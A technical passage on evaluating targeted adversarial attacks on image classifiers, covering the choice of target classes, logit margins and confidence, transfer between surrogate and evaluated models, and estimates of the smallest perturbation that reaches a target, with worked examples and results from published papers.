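A random draw also adds noise. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) found that random targets made its results on transfer between models fluctuate a lot, since a cat is easier to turn into a dog than into an airplane. It suggests choosing targets by rank instead. In the six-image example, if each of the five images gets one random target, the expected success rate is 40%, but there is a 5% chance of getting 0% and a 5% chance of getting 80%. With 1,000 images, the draw adds a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. That is tolerable for one model, but two models tested on separate draws could differ by a few points because of the draws alone.

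A fixed list removes this noise from comparisons because every model is tested on the same image-target pairs. But the list may still be unrepresentative. If it happens to contain mostly hard targets, every model will look robust.

### A table of true and target classes

With few classes, an evaluator can attack every pair and report the results by true class and target. This is the table for the five images at a budget of 8:

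| True class | To cat | To dog | To ship | To truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | – | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| dog | 1 of 1 | – | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| ship | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | – | 1 of 1 |
| truck | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | – |
| All | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The overall rate of 40% doesn't show that the attacker can get both cats classified as dogs but neither as a truck. The table also isn't symmetric, because the attacker can get the ship classified as a truck but not the truck as a ship.

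Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, found the same patterns in real models. For each of 500 CIFAR-10 images, they tried to reach each of the nine wrong classes by changing a single pixel. On one of their three networks, the attack succeeded for 19.82% of the image-target pairs, but it reached at least one wrong class for 68.71% of the images. It often changed the predicted class from cat to dog, but hardly ever from cat to automobile. Most pairs of classes were about equally vulnerable in both directions, but in a further test on the original CIFAR-10 images, the attack often changed ship to airplane and much less often did the reverse.

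In such a table, "hardest target" can mean the hardest class for each image or the hardest class for the whole data set. Carlini and Wagner pick it for each image, which gives a success rate of 0% in the example. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* picks one class for the whole data set, which gives 25% in the example, where that class is ship. The single-class rate can't be lower than the per-image rate when every image counts for the same targets, so the two numbers shouldn't appear side by side without labels. Across that paper's three data sets and four image sizes, reaching the hardest class in 90% of attempts took 1.4 to 1.9 times the mean squared error needed for an average target.

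The paper also defines an overall risk that gives every cell of the table equal weight. In the example, this risk is 37.5%, compared with 40% when the pairs are pooled.

A complete table for ImageNet would have 999,000 cells, and most test sets are far too small to fill it. But an evaluator can fill the few cells that matter to a particular attacker by collecting enough images of those classes.

### Targets chosen by meaning

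Filus and Cruz-Duarte object to both random and least likely targets, and propose choosing targets by the meaning of the class names instead. The least likely class depends on the model and on incidental details of the image, such as the background or a second object. This makes it hard to explain why an image received its target, or to compare models whose targets differ.

Their method turns each class name, such as "school bus", into a vector with a pretrained model. They tried CLIP and two language models, BERT and TinyLLAMA. For each true class, they measure the cosine similarity between its vector and every other class's vector, then store the most and least similar classes in a look-up table. The table never changes, so every image of a school bus gets the same two targets on every classifier. As a baseline, they used WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree.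 Someone has to match each class to a WordNet entry by hand, and WordNet gives many distant classes the same similarity score.

They tested the targets on images from the NeurIPS 2017 competition. Averaged over their five attacks and three classifiers, the targeted success rates were:

| Source of the targets | Most similar class | Least similar class |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 56% | 44% |
| CLIP | 55% | 39% |
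| BERT | 48% | 41% |
| TinyLLAMA | 46% | 40% |

WordNet and CLIP were best at finding easy targets, and all three pretrained models found harder targets than WordNet did.

The averages understate how much the target matters for weak attacks, because they include strong attacks that succeed with almost any target. With CLIP's targets, projected gradient descent succeeded at least 99% of the time on every classifier, whether the target was similar or not. A related attack that adds momentum was nearly as strong. The published success rates of the other three attacks average 26% for similar targets and about 1% for dissimilar ones. An evaluator who sees no gap between easy and hard targets should try a smaller budget before concluding that the model is equally vulnerable to every target class.

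Filus and Cruz-Duarte also report a dissimilarity metric, which measures how far the new prediction is from the true class. They use the classifier's weights to rank the classes by similarity to the true class, then divide the rank of the new prediction by the number of classes. On ImageNet, a correct prediction scores 0, the closest wrong class about 0.001, and the most distant class 1. They average these scores over all images. For the most similar targets, the average ranged from 0.12 with WordNet to 0.22 with TinyLLAMA. For the least similar, it ranged from 0.29 with WordNet to 0.31 with CLIP.

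Unlike the success rate, this metric gives partial credit when an attack misses its target but still pushes the prediction far from the true class. Middling values are therefore ambiguous, since a score of 0.3 could mean that every prediction moved a moderate distance, or that some reached a very distant target and the rest barely moved. The metric also relies on similarity as measured by the classifier, which varies between classifiers and may not match human judgment.

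The same calculation works without any images, by comparing each true class directly with its assigned target. Filus and Cruz-Duarte found that this version gave much the same pattern as the results after the attacks, so an evaluator can use it to check a list of targets before running any attacks.

### Averages that hide the hard cases

Some images are hard to push toward any target. Averaging over random images hides them, just as averaging over random targets hides hard classes. The clearest evidence comes from data poisoning, where the attacker changes the training data but not the test image. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call that test image the "target" and the wrong class the attacker wants for it the "poison class".

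They took 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes and tried to make a model classify each one as each of the nine other classes, for 900 attacks in all. They replaced 1% of the training data and repeated every attack on eight newly trained models. The average success rate was 78.94%, but few attacks were close to average. In 58.67% of the 900 cases, the attack worked all eight times, and in 17.44%, it worked less than 40% of the time.

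Xu and colleagues could predict much of this without running any attacks. They trained 100 clean models and recorded how often each image was classified correctly during training. Among planes, the attack success rate was 47.28% for the 50 images classified correctly most often and 93.83% for the 50 classified correctly least often. The poison class also mattered. For ships, the average success rate ranged from 67% with the hardest poison class to 93% with the easiest. The prediction method failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and they attribute the failure to too few training images per class.

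They recommend that evaluators report success on the hardest images instead of random ones. This is useful for judging an attack, since a strong attack should work on hard cases, but unsuitable for judging a defence, because an attacker who is free to choose will pick the easy images. The percentages apply only to poisoning, but the same breakdown is easy to produce for attacks on inputs, so evaluators should report the spread of success across images as well as the mean.

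### Matching the targets to the attacker's goal

The attacker's goal should decide the targets:

| What the attacker wants | Which targets to test |
|---|---|
| Any error | the easiest target for each image, or an untargeted attack |
| One particular class, whatever the image | that class, on every eligible image |
| One particular confusion, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit | that single pair, on many images of the true class |
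| A class that the evaluator can't predict | random targets, several per image if possible |
| Full control over the output | every wrong class, with the hardest-target rate reported |

If the attacker would accept any of several classes, the evaluator should treat them as one set of acceptable targets. The runner-up and least likely classes don't correspond to an attacker's goal, but they take little compute to find and can stand in for the easiest and hardest targets. The report should still call them "runner-up" and "least likely". To compare models, it is best to use a fixed list of targets that doesn't depend on any model's outputs.

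The evaluator should fix the list of targets before running the attack, so that the results can't influence the choice, and publish it with the scores. Each line should give the image identifier, true class and target. The evaluator should also report the selection rule, any random seed, and the model whose probabilities determined the ranking. For easiest and hardest targets, which are known only after the attacks finish, the evaluator should publish the result for every image-target pair they tried, so that readers can recompute the rate under a different rule.

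## Measuring margins, confidence and transfer to other models

A success rate counts all failed attacks the same, whether the target class ranked a close second or far behind in last place. The model's logits and probabilities show how close each failed attack came to succeeding and by what margin each successful one did. They may also help predict whether a modified input will work on another model that the attacker can't inspect.

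### Margins, probability and rank

Image 1 of the six-image example is a cat, and the attacker needs a change of 9 steps to make the classifier call it a truck. With a budget of 8, he has to fail. Suppose his best attempt gives these logits: cat 2.0, dog 3.1, ship 0.5 and truck 2.9. The classifier outputs "dog". Four measures describe the result:

- untargeted margin, the highest wrong logit minus the true class's logit: 3.1 − 2.0 = 1.1
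- targeted margin, the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other class: 2.9 − 3.1 = −0.2
- target's probability: e^2.9 / (e^2.0 + e^3.1 + e^0.5 + e^2.9) ≈ 0.37
- target's rank: second of four

A positive margin means a hit, so this attempt is an untargeted hit but a targeted miss. A common mistake is to subtract the true class's logit from the target's, which gives 2.9 − 2.0 = 0.9. This looks like a targeted hit, although the classifier outputs "dog".

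Margins can distinguish two models with the same success rate. If both have a targeted success rate of 40%, but the misses have margins near −0.2 on one model and near −15 on the other, a slightly larger perturbation may be enough to turn the first model's misses into successes. The mean margin can hide this difference because a few extreme values dominate it. The median is a better summary, as is the share of image-target pairs whose targeted margin exceeds each of several thresholds. At a threshold of zero, that share is the targeted success rate.

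The target's probability is easier to read than a margin but doesn't always show whether the attack succeeded. A target with a probability above 50% is always the predicted class. Below that, the prediction depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. A target can be predicted with just over 25% when there are four classes, or just over 0.1% when there are 1,000. In the one-pixel experiments of Su and colleagues, the wrong classes that an ImageNet classifier predicted had an average probability of only 22.91%, whereas the truck in the cat example has a probability of 37% and is not the predicted class.

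When a system returns probabilities but not logits, an evaluator can still recover the targeted margin by dividing the target's probability by the highest other probability and taking the natural logarithm. Here that is ln(0.368 / 0.449), or −0.2. The method fails if the system omits either probability or rounds it to zero.

### Logits on different scales

A developer can double every logit by doubling the weights and biases of a network's last layer. The network then makes exactly the same decisions, but several of the measures change:

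| Measure | Original logits | Doubled logits |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted margin | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Targeted margin | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Dog's probability | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Truck's probability | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Truck's rank | 2 | 2 |

The truck's probability barely changes in this case, but multiplying the original logits by ten would reduce it to 0.12. So a difference in margin or probability between two models may reflect only the scale of their logits.

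Carlini and Wagner studied defensive distillation, a training method intended to make networks robust. The softmax divides every logit by a constant, here 100, during training but not at test time, which leaves the network with very large logits. Their absolute values added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. Margins probably grew by a similar factor, about 80, but the mean L2 distance to a random target on MNIST rose by only a quarter, from 1.76 to 2.2. Judging robustness by margins would therefore have greatly overstated the improvement.

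Rank is one remedy, since scaling the logits can't change their order. But it is coarse, because a target in second place might trail by 0.2 or by 20, and every hit has rank 1. Rank can also be misleading. If four classes have nearly equal logits, the target may rank fourth but trail by only 0.2, which is closer to success than ranking second and trailing by 6.

A ratio keeps more detail. One version divides the targeted margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat, this gives −0.2 / (3.1 − 2.0) = −0.18, both before and after doubling the logits.

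The ratio also has defects, because it depends on a class that isn't in contention. If the cat's logit fell to 0.9 while the dog's and truck's stayed the same, the ratio would halve from −0.18 to −0.09. For hits, the ratio can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 whenever the two runners-up tie, whether the target leads them by 1 or by 100. It also corrects only for a factor that multiplies all the logits equally. Nor does a ratio of −0.18 measure how much more the image would have to change. I would use margins to compare attempts on one model, and rank or distance to compare models.

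### The confidence parameter κ

In the finished version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, the f6 penalty described earlier becomes:

max( highest other logit − target's logit, −κ )

The first term is the targeted margin with its sign reversed. When κ is 0, the penalty stops falling once the target ties with the highest-scoring other class, as before. When κ is 5, it keeps falling until the target leads by 5. So κ is the targeted margin that the attacker aims for, which can differ from the one the attack achieves.

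A logit lead of κ makes the target e^κ times as probable as the runner-up, which is about 148 times for κ = 5 and 485 million times for κ = 20. With ten classes, κ = 5 guarantees the target a probability of at least 0.94. At κ = 20 and above, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds that probability to exactly 1, so only the margin shows how far ahead the target is.

Su and colleagues compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that how often an attack achieves a large logit lead doesn't measure a model's robustness. At κ = 40, the attack almost never succeeded against MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network designed for phones, although the distances showed it to be one of the most vulnerable of the 18. They explain that logit ranges differ between networks, so a lead of 40 is much harder to get on some than on others. This is the scale problem again, and it affects any success rate that requires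 a fixed logit margin.

### Average confidence over successes

Many evaluators report the average probability of the target class over successful attempts as the attack's confidence, but this number can rise when the attack gets worse.

Suppose a thorough attack reaches all 6 reachable targets among the 15 image-target pairs of the six-image example, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.50. Its average confidence is 0.67. A weaker attack reaches only the first two, with the same probabilities, so its average is 0.93. The weaker attack scores higher only because its average leaves out the four lower-probability targets that it failed to reach.

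Su and colleagues found a similar effect in the one-pixel study when they compared a directed search with random changes to single pixels. On one network, the directed search caused errors on 68.71% of images, with an average confidence of 79.40%. The random search caused errors on 49.70%, but with a higher average confidence of 87.73%, probably because it succeeded mostly on easy images. The directed search also stopped once the target's probability passed 50%, while the random search kept the highest probability from 100 tries. On another network, VGG16, the random search had a lower success rate and lower confidence, so a reader can't correct for the bias by subtracting a constant.

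If failures count as zero, the first comparison becomes 55% for the directed search and 44% for the random one, which ranks the better attack first. A more informative average uses the target's actual probability in every attempt, including failures. To compare the model's confidence in the target when attacks succeed, an evaluator can also average only over pairs on which both attacks succeed.

### Error rate and matching rate

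So far, the attacker could inspect the model. When he can't and has to prepare his inputs on a surrogate, two rates describe the result:

- error rate: the share of inputs prepared on the surrogate that the evaluated model misclassifies;
- matching rate: the share that the evaluated model assigns to the target.

The matching rate comes from *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016). They measured untargeted transfer by the remaining accuracy, which is 100% minus the error rate.

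Su and colleagues calculate the matching rate over all the inputs prepared on the surrogate, including those that failed there. This measures how often the whole procedure works. A low rate may mean either that the examples don't transfer or that the search failed on the surrogate, so the evaluator should report the surrogate's success rate as well. Su and colleagues also use the top-k rule with k = 5, so their matching rates aren't comparable with top-1 rates.

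Sometimes the two models don't have the same classes. Liu and colleagues sent ImageNet attacks to Clarifai, a commercial service whose labels differed from ImageNet's, so they had to judge by eye whether a returned label was close enough to the target. For the target "stupa", a Buddhist monument, Clarifai returned labels such as "Buddha" and "temple". An evaluator in this position should write down the acceptable labels beforehand.

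### Whether a larger margin predicts transfer

Carlini and Wagner reasoned that an adversarial example is more likely to transfer if it crosses the surrogate's boundary by a large margin, because the other model's boundary may lie further away. They trained two MNIST models, each on half of the training data, and raised κ, the attack's confidence parameter, from 0 to 40. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. When they replaced the second model with a defensively distilled one, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40.

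This shows that requiring a larger margin improves transfer in an easy setting, with small images, ten classes and two models trained in much the same way. The margin itself may not be what causes the transfer, because a higher κ also makes the attack change the image more, and a larger change can damage recognition on any model.

The results on ImageNet are less encouraging. Su and colleagues tested all 306 ordered pairs of their 18 classifiers. Raising κ made untargeted attacks transfer more often, but even high-κ examples transferred far less often than those from a simpler method that repeats the fast gradient sign step several times. The single-step version transferred best in untargeted attacks, but in targeted attacks it reached its target on the surrogate less than 3% of the time. The size of the changes differed between attacks, which may explain part of the gap.

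Transfer also depended on the surrogate. For both kinds of attack, examples from two older networks, VGG16 and VGG19, transferred better than examples from the others. Transfer could also be one-sided. Examples from VGG16 often worked on Inception-v2, but the reverse was rare.

A larger margin predicts better transfer when everything else about the attack stays the same, but it predicts little when the attack or the surrogate changes. To test this for a given pair of models, an evaluator can fix the perturbation budget, record each example's targeted margin on the surrogate, group the examples by margin, and compare the groups' matching rates.

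### Why the target seldom transfers

Liu and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs that five classifiers all labelled correctly, and chose a target class for each by hand, far in meaning from the true class. They then made untargeted and targeted adversarial examples against each classifier and tested them on the other four. Those classifiers mislabelled 61% to 95% of the untargeted examples. The targeted examples always produced the target label on the classifier they were made against, but the other classifiers gave that label to between 0% and 4% of them (the matching rate). Allowing more distortion didn't improve targeted transfer.

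These changes were large, with a root-mean-square change per pixel value of about 23 on the 0–255 scale, while an L∞ budget of 16/255 allows at most 16. Random noise never produced a target match on any of the five models, so general damage to the image probably doesn't explain even the few matches that occurred.

To see why the two rates differ so much, Liu and colleagues mapped how five models label the images around one photograph, varying the image along a random direction and the direction in which one model's loss changes fastest. The region labelled with the true class had much the same outline on all five models, but further out the models disagreed about the labels. An untargeted attack can transfer by leaving the shared region, while a targeted attack transfers only if the models also agree on the label outside it. This evidence covers only one plane around one photograph, but it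 fits the measured rates.

They got better results by attacking four classifiers together and testing on the fifth:

| Evaluated model | Matching rate |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 46% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% |
| ResNet-152 | 38% |
| VGG16 | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% |

Three of the five models are ResNets, which share a design but differ in depth. Whenever one of them was evaluated, the other two were among the surrogates, which may be why the ResNets have the highest rates. The lower rows are probably a better guide for a system of unknown design. The changes were also larger than before, about 30 instead of 23.

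On Clarifai, 76% of the targeted examples prepared on four surrogate models received labels unrelated to the true class, but only 18% received labels close to the target. With VGG16 as the only surrogate, the figures were 57% and 2%.

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports a similar contrast for an attack that adds momentum to its search, with error rates as high as 87.9% on some models but matching rates of about 20% at best. The paper's own method achieves the much higher success rates given earlier, but it also uses the evaluated model's outputs, so its rates shouldn't be compared directly with matching rates from a single attempt made without those outputs.

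### Targeted transfer in 2026

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested newer attacks on newer networks. The surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50. The evaluated models were ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network, and ViT-B and Swin-B, which use the transformer design. None of the four had any special training for robustness, and all of them classified the 500 test images correctly. With an L∞ budget of 16/255, the results were:

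| Attack | Year | Mean error rate, untargeted | Target reached on the surrogate | Mean matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2018 | 6.2% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| FAP | 2024 | 17.1% | 73.0% | 0.1% |
| BFA | 2024 | 51.4% | 27.0% | 0.6% |
| P2FA | 2025 | 30.2% | 64.4% | 0.7% |
| AWT | 2025 | 50.2% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 2025 | 71.9% | 100.0% | 11.7% |
| MEF | 2026 | 49.4% | 61.8% | 1.6% |

PGD is projected gradient descent, and researchers designed the other six attacks to transfer. BFA and AWT caused errors on about half of the images but almost never produced the target. PGD reached the target on nearly every image on the surrogate but on none on the other models, so even near-perfect targeted success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of the matching rate. OPS did best, with 20.2% on ConvNeXt-B, 10.6% on ViT-B and 4.4% on Swin-B.

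An attacker might exceed these rates, because the test used a single surrogate, excluded attacks that combine several surrogates, and limited each search to ten steps. AWT and BFA usually missed the target even on the surrogate, so part of their failure comes from the search rather than from transfer.

The choice of surrogate can also matter more than the choice of attack. When the surrogate was a Swin-B trained to resist attacks, plain PGD caused a mean untargeted error rate of 78.5% on the same kind of ordinary classifiers, compared with 6.2% when the surrogate was the ordinary ResNet-50. A low transfer rate from one surrogate is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Attacks may also fail to transfer between models with the same design. With a budget of 4/255, PGD examples prepared on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled a robustly trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time.

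The same paper has much higher targeted rates for purifiers, which clean an image before a classifier sees it. Adversarial images made using one purifier reached the target through eight others 62% to 97% of the time, again at 16/255. However, all the purifiers fed the same ResNet-50 classifier, and the attacker had full access to it, so these rates show only that the attack transfers between purifiers, not to other classifiers.

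The paper defends the design by noting that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee transfer. In an untargeted test at 4/255, images prepared against a simple averaging filter got past DiffPure, a purifier based on a diffusion model, only 7.4% of the time, even though both defenses used the same classifier. This fairly answers the objection that the result was inevitable, but the high rates still apply only to an attacker who knows the classifier.

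The paper's vision-language tests are all untargeted. The systems answered questions about images using the same language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and differed only in their image encoder, which was either the ordinary CLIP or one of three versions trained for robustness. At 16/255, images prepared on CLIP caused wrong answers on the robust systems less than 1% of the time, while images prepared on one robust system caused wrong answers on another 24% to 35% of the time. These error rates don't measure how often an attacker could obtain one chosen answer, and the ImageNet results above show that this matching rate can be far lower.

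### Dividing by success on the evaluated model

A transferred attack may fail because it doesn't suit the evaluated model or because that model resists attacks in general. To separate the two, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* divides the transfer success rate by the success rate of the same attack when the attacker prepares it directly on the evaluated model:

normalized transfer success = transfer success / direct success on the evaluated model

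The ratio helps when the evaluated models differ in robustness. In one test on robustly trained classifiers, PGD examples from a ResNet-50 succeeded on 3.6% of images on Swin-B and 1.4% on ConvNeXt-B, while direct attacks succeeded on 32.4% and 14.2%. Dividing transfer success by direct success gives normalized rates of 11% and 10%, so transfer lost about the same share of the direct attack's success on both models. The lower raw transfer rate on ConvNeXt-B therefore mostly reflects that the model was harder to attack in general.

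The ratio misleads when an evaluator uses it to rank attacks, because a weak direct attack makes the denominator small. These are the untargeted results for examples that PGD and OPS prepared on a robust ViT-B and tried on a robust Swin-B, at 4/255:

| Attack | Transfer success | Direct success | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.4% | 32.4% | 17% |
| OPS | 3.6% | 8.4% | 43% |

OPS fooled fewer images than PGD, but it looks more than twice as good at transferring because its direct attack was poor. If both rates use the best direct result, 32.4%, as the denominator, they become 17% for PGD and 11% for OPS.

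The ratio can exceed 100%. In the vision-language tests at 16/255, images prepared on TeCoA, one of the robust encoders, succeeded on 34.8% of questions with another, SimCLIP, while the direct attack on SimCLIP succeeded on 33.2%. A perfect direct attack would have succeeded at least as often as the transferred images, because it could have found the same permitted changes. With 500 questions, the direct attack must have missed at least 8 successes. The evaluator should add the missed successes to the direct attack's total, which brings the ratio to 100% or less.

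Small denominators also make the ratio unstable. OPS's direct attack on the robust ConvNeXt-B succeeded for only 22 of 500 images, so one more transferred success raises its normalized rate there by 4.5 percentage points. The ratio is undefined when the direct attack never succeeds.

For a targeted evaluation, both rates must measure targeted success on the same image-target pairs. If the numerator is a matching rate and the denominator is an untargeted success rate, the ratio mixes the difficulty of transfer with the difficulty of reaching the target. On undefended classifiers, a strong direct attack reaches almost every target, so normalizing changes little. Evaluations should always report the two original rates next to the ratio, because an attacker with only a surrogate gets the unnormalized rate.

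## Measuring the smallest change that reaches the target

Success rates and margins describe an attack at a perturbation budget the evaluator chose. An evaluator who measures distance doesn't have to choose a budget, because they record how many steps the attacker needs to reach the target rather than whether the attacker reaches it within, for example, 8 steps.

This distance is the smallest targeted perturbation, the minimum of ‖x' − x‖ over all valid inputs x' with f(x') = t.

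The six-image table lists these distances under L∞. On a real model, an attack can usually only estimate them.

### Estimating the distance

Some attacks, including projected gradient descent, take a budget and return a hit or a miss. To get a distance from such an attack, Dong and colleagues run a binary search over budgets. Suppose an evaluator wants the distance from image 1, a cat, to truck, and starts with the range from 0 to 16 steps:

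1. At a budget of 8, the attack misses, so the search moves up.
2. At 12, it hits, so the search moves down.
3. At 10, it hits again.
4. At 9, it hits, and the search ends with a distance of 9.

This search works only if the attack succeeds at every budget above the true distance, and real attacks sometimes fail. If the attack missed at 12 by chance, the search would move up to 14, then down to 13, and report 13. The evaluator should also measure the size of each successful change, because an attack with a budget of 12 may return an image that is only 11 steps away.

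Other attacks look for the smallest change directly. Carlini and Wagner minimise a sum:

distance + c × penalty

The penalty is zero once the model predicts the target class, and the constant c weights reaching the target against staying close to the original image. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best result for any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. The method is slow, and their comparison of penalties used 20 rounds of 10,000 gradient steps, or 200,000 steps for each image-target pair.

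Newer methods save time by changing the budget during a single run. Scionis and colleagues adapted projected gradient descent so that the budget shrinks towards the smallest successful distance so far when the attack reaches the target, and grows when it doesn't.

Every estimate is an upper bound, because a better search might find a smaller change that reaches the target. The error varies a lot. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used formal verification to find the true minimum on small networks, and Carlini and Wagner's attack often came within 6.6% to 13% of it. The same attack did much worse on a larger network trained to resist attacks. There, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) measured a median targeted L2 distance of 4.79 with Carlini and Wagner's attack, nearly three times as large as the 1.70 it measured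 with its own.

### The success-budget curve

A success-budget curve shows, for each budget, the share of image-target pairs whose target the attack reaches within it. Once the evaluator has a distance for every pair, he can draw the whole curve by counting how many distances fall within each budget. For the five correctly classified images in the example, the curves pass through these points:

| Budget | Easiest target | All pairs | Hardest target |
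|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 80% | 33% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| 9 | 80% | 53% | 40% |
| 10 | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| 12 | 100% | 87% | 80% |
| 14 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A curve's height at a budget of 8 is the success rate at that budget. The median distance is the budget at which the curve first reaches 50%. It is 4 for the easiest target, 9 for all pairs and 12 for the hardest target. Because the measured distances are upper bounds, the true curve is at or above the measured one at every budget, and the true median is at most the measured median.

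Evaluators can read other percentiles from the same curve. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* reports the distortion within which 90% of attacks succeed. Across all pairs in the example, this distortion is 13 steps. A high percentile describes the hardest pairs, so it suits someone who wants to know how much control an attacker has. A defender worried about the weakest points needs a low percentile, such as the 10th, which is 3 steps here.

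The gap between the hardest and average targets also depends on the distance measure. That paper uses mean squared error, which is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of pixel values. Reaching the hardest target takes 1.4 to 1.9 times the mean squared error of reaching an average one, but only about 1.2 to 1.4 times the L2 distance.

The choice of unit can reverse a trend. For untargeted attacks on one undefended classifier of vegetable seeds, the 90% figure fell from 0.00000174 for 64×64 images to 0.000000173 for 400×400 images, which makes the larger images look ten times as easy to attack. In L2, the same figures rise from about 0.15 to 0.29, because the larger images have 39 times as many pixel values. Evaluators who compare models with different input sizes should state the unit they used, or compare the ratio of targeted to untargeted distance within each size.

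### Attacks without a budget

An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always reach the target. Its success rate therefore shows whether the attack works, while its distances show how robust the model is. A success rate below 100% is not evidence that the model is robust.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks and uses the unlimited success rate as a check of this kind. On CIFAR-10 under L2, one implementation succeeded on only 38.3% of images, which suggests a fault in the software or its settings.

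An evaluator who wants a success rate from a minimum-distance attack has to impose a budget afterwards. Dong and colleagues do this by counting any result beyond the budget as a failure.

### Averaging over successes only

Many attacks stop at a budget or run out of time, so some pairs have no measured distance. Averaging only the distances from successful attacks can give a badly wrong result.

In the example, an attack with a budget of 8 reaches the target for six of the 15 pairs, at distances of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which average 4.5. The mean over all 15 pairs is about 8.5, because the nine missing pairs need the largest changes. The mean over successes also rises with the budget, from 3 at a budget of 4 to 4.5 at 8 and 6.5 at 10, although the model is the same.

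The same error can make a weak attack look better than a strong one. In Carlini and Wagner's hardest-target test, the mean distance was 2.93 for the f2 penalty and 6.03 for f6, but f2 succeeded on only 18% of the images and f6 on all of them. If f6 found the same distances as f2 on that 18%, its mean on the other 82%, where f2 failed, was about 6.7.

The error can also go the other way, making an attack that succeeds more often look worse. Those figures come from attacks that kept the pixels in range with a change of variables. When Carlini and Wagner instead clipped the pixels after each step, f2 succeeded on 53% of images, nearly three times as many as before, but its mean distance rose more than sixfold, to 18.90. A mean over successes depends on both how close the successful examples are and which pairs the attack succeeded on, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

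### Treating misses as censored

A miss at a budget of 8 means this attack needs more than 8 steps for that pair, though a stronger one might need fewer. Statisticians call a value censored when they know only that it lies beyond some limit.

The median works well with censored distances because it depends only on their order. For the easiest target, a budget of 8 is enough to give a median of 4, even though the attack never reaches any target on image 5. Across all pairs, the attack reaches only 6 of 15 targets within that budget, so the evaluator should report the median as "more than 8". Raising the budget to 9 adds two hits, which makes the median 9.

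If fewer than half of the pairs succeed, an evaluator can still report a lower percentile or the curve up to the budget. The evaluator can also report a capped mean, which counts every miss as a distance equal to the budget. At a budget of 8, the capped mean for the example is (27 + 9 × 8) / 15 = 6.6. A weaker attack that reached only the three closest targets would have a capped mean of 7.0, which correctly ranks it as worse, although its mean over successes would be lower, at 3.0. Capped means are comparable only when they use the same cap.

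### Targeted and untargeted distances on six models

Brendel and colleagues measured median distances for both targeted and untargeted attacks in 2019. Most attacks start near the original image and search for an image that the model classifies differently. Their targeted attack instead starts from a real image that the model already assigns to the target class. It moves towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary, then follows the boundary to the point closest to the original that it can find.

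They tested six models on 1,000 images each and tuned every attack, trying up to 96 settings for Carlini and Wagner's. Their own attack gave these median L2 distances:

| Model | Images | Untargeted | Targeted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on adversarial examples | MNIST | 1.15 | 1.70 | 1.5 |
| Trained for provable robustness | MNIST | 1.62 | 2.31 | 1.4 |
| Defensive distillation | MNIST | 1.07 | 2.05 | 1.9 |
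| Trained on adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 1.16 | 1.6 |
| Logit pairing, a variant of such training | ImageNet, 64×64 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 5.7 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.40 | 3.1 |

The ratios are largest on ImageNet, perhaps because one of its 999 wrong classes is usually close to the image, while any particular target usually isn't.

Two of the MNIST models also rank differently by targeted distance than by untargeted distance. The distilled network is slightly less robust than the adversarially trained one under untargeted attacks (median distance 1.07 against 1.15) but more robust under targeted attacks (2.05 against 1.70). This reversal doesn't appear with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which performs poorly on the adversarially trained network and so gives it much larger distances than the distilled one in both cases (3.24 against 1.09 untargeted, 4.79 against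 2.09 targeted).

Two older attacks, SparseFool and the saliency map attack, sometimes failed too often to give a median. Brendel and colleagues left those entries blank, which is much better than averaging the few successes.

The distances date from 2019, and later attacks may have found smaller ones. The results also depend on the software. The faulty implementation in *AttackBench*, which had a 38.3% success rate, is the Foolbox library's version of the attack by Brendel and colleagues. Their original code also crashed if any image was still correctly classified after the attack chose its starting points.

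### AttackBench's optimality score

A median distance doesn't show how much smaller the distances could have been. Cinà and colleagues estimate this by comparing each attack with the best results of all the attacks together:

1. Run every attack on the same images, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image.
2. For each image, keep the smallest distance that any attack found. These distances describe an imaginary best attack.
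3. For each attack, plot robust accuracy against the budget and measure the area under the curve, up to the budget ε₀ at which the best attack leaves no image correctly classified.
4. Compare the areas:

optimality = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − attack's area) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − best attack's area)

An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 1, and an attack that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0. The final score is the average over several models.

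The area is the mean distance, counting images that the model misclassifies from the start as 0 and distances beyond ε₀ as ε₀.

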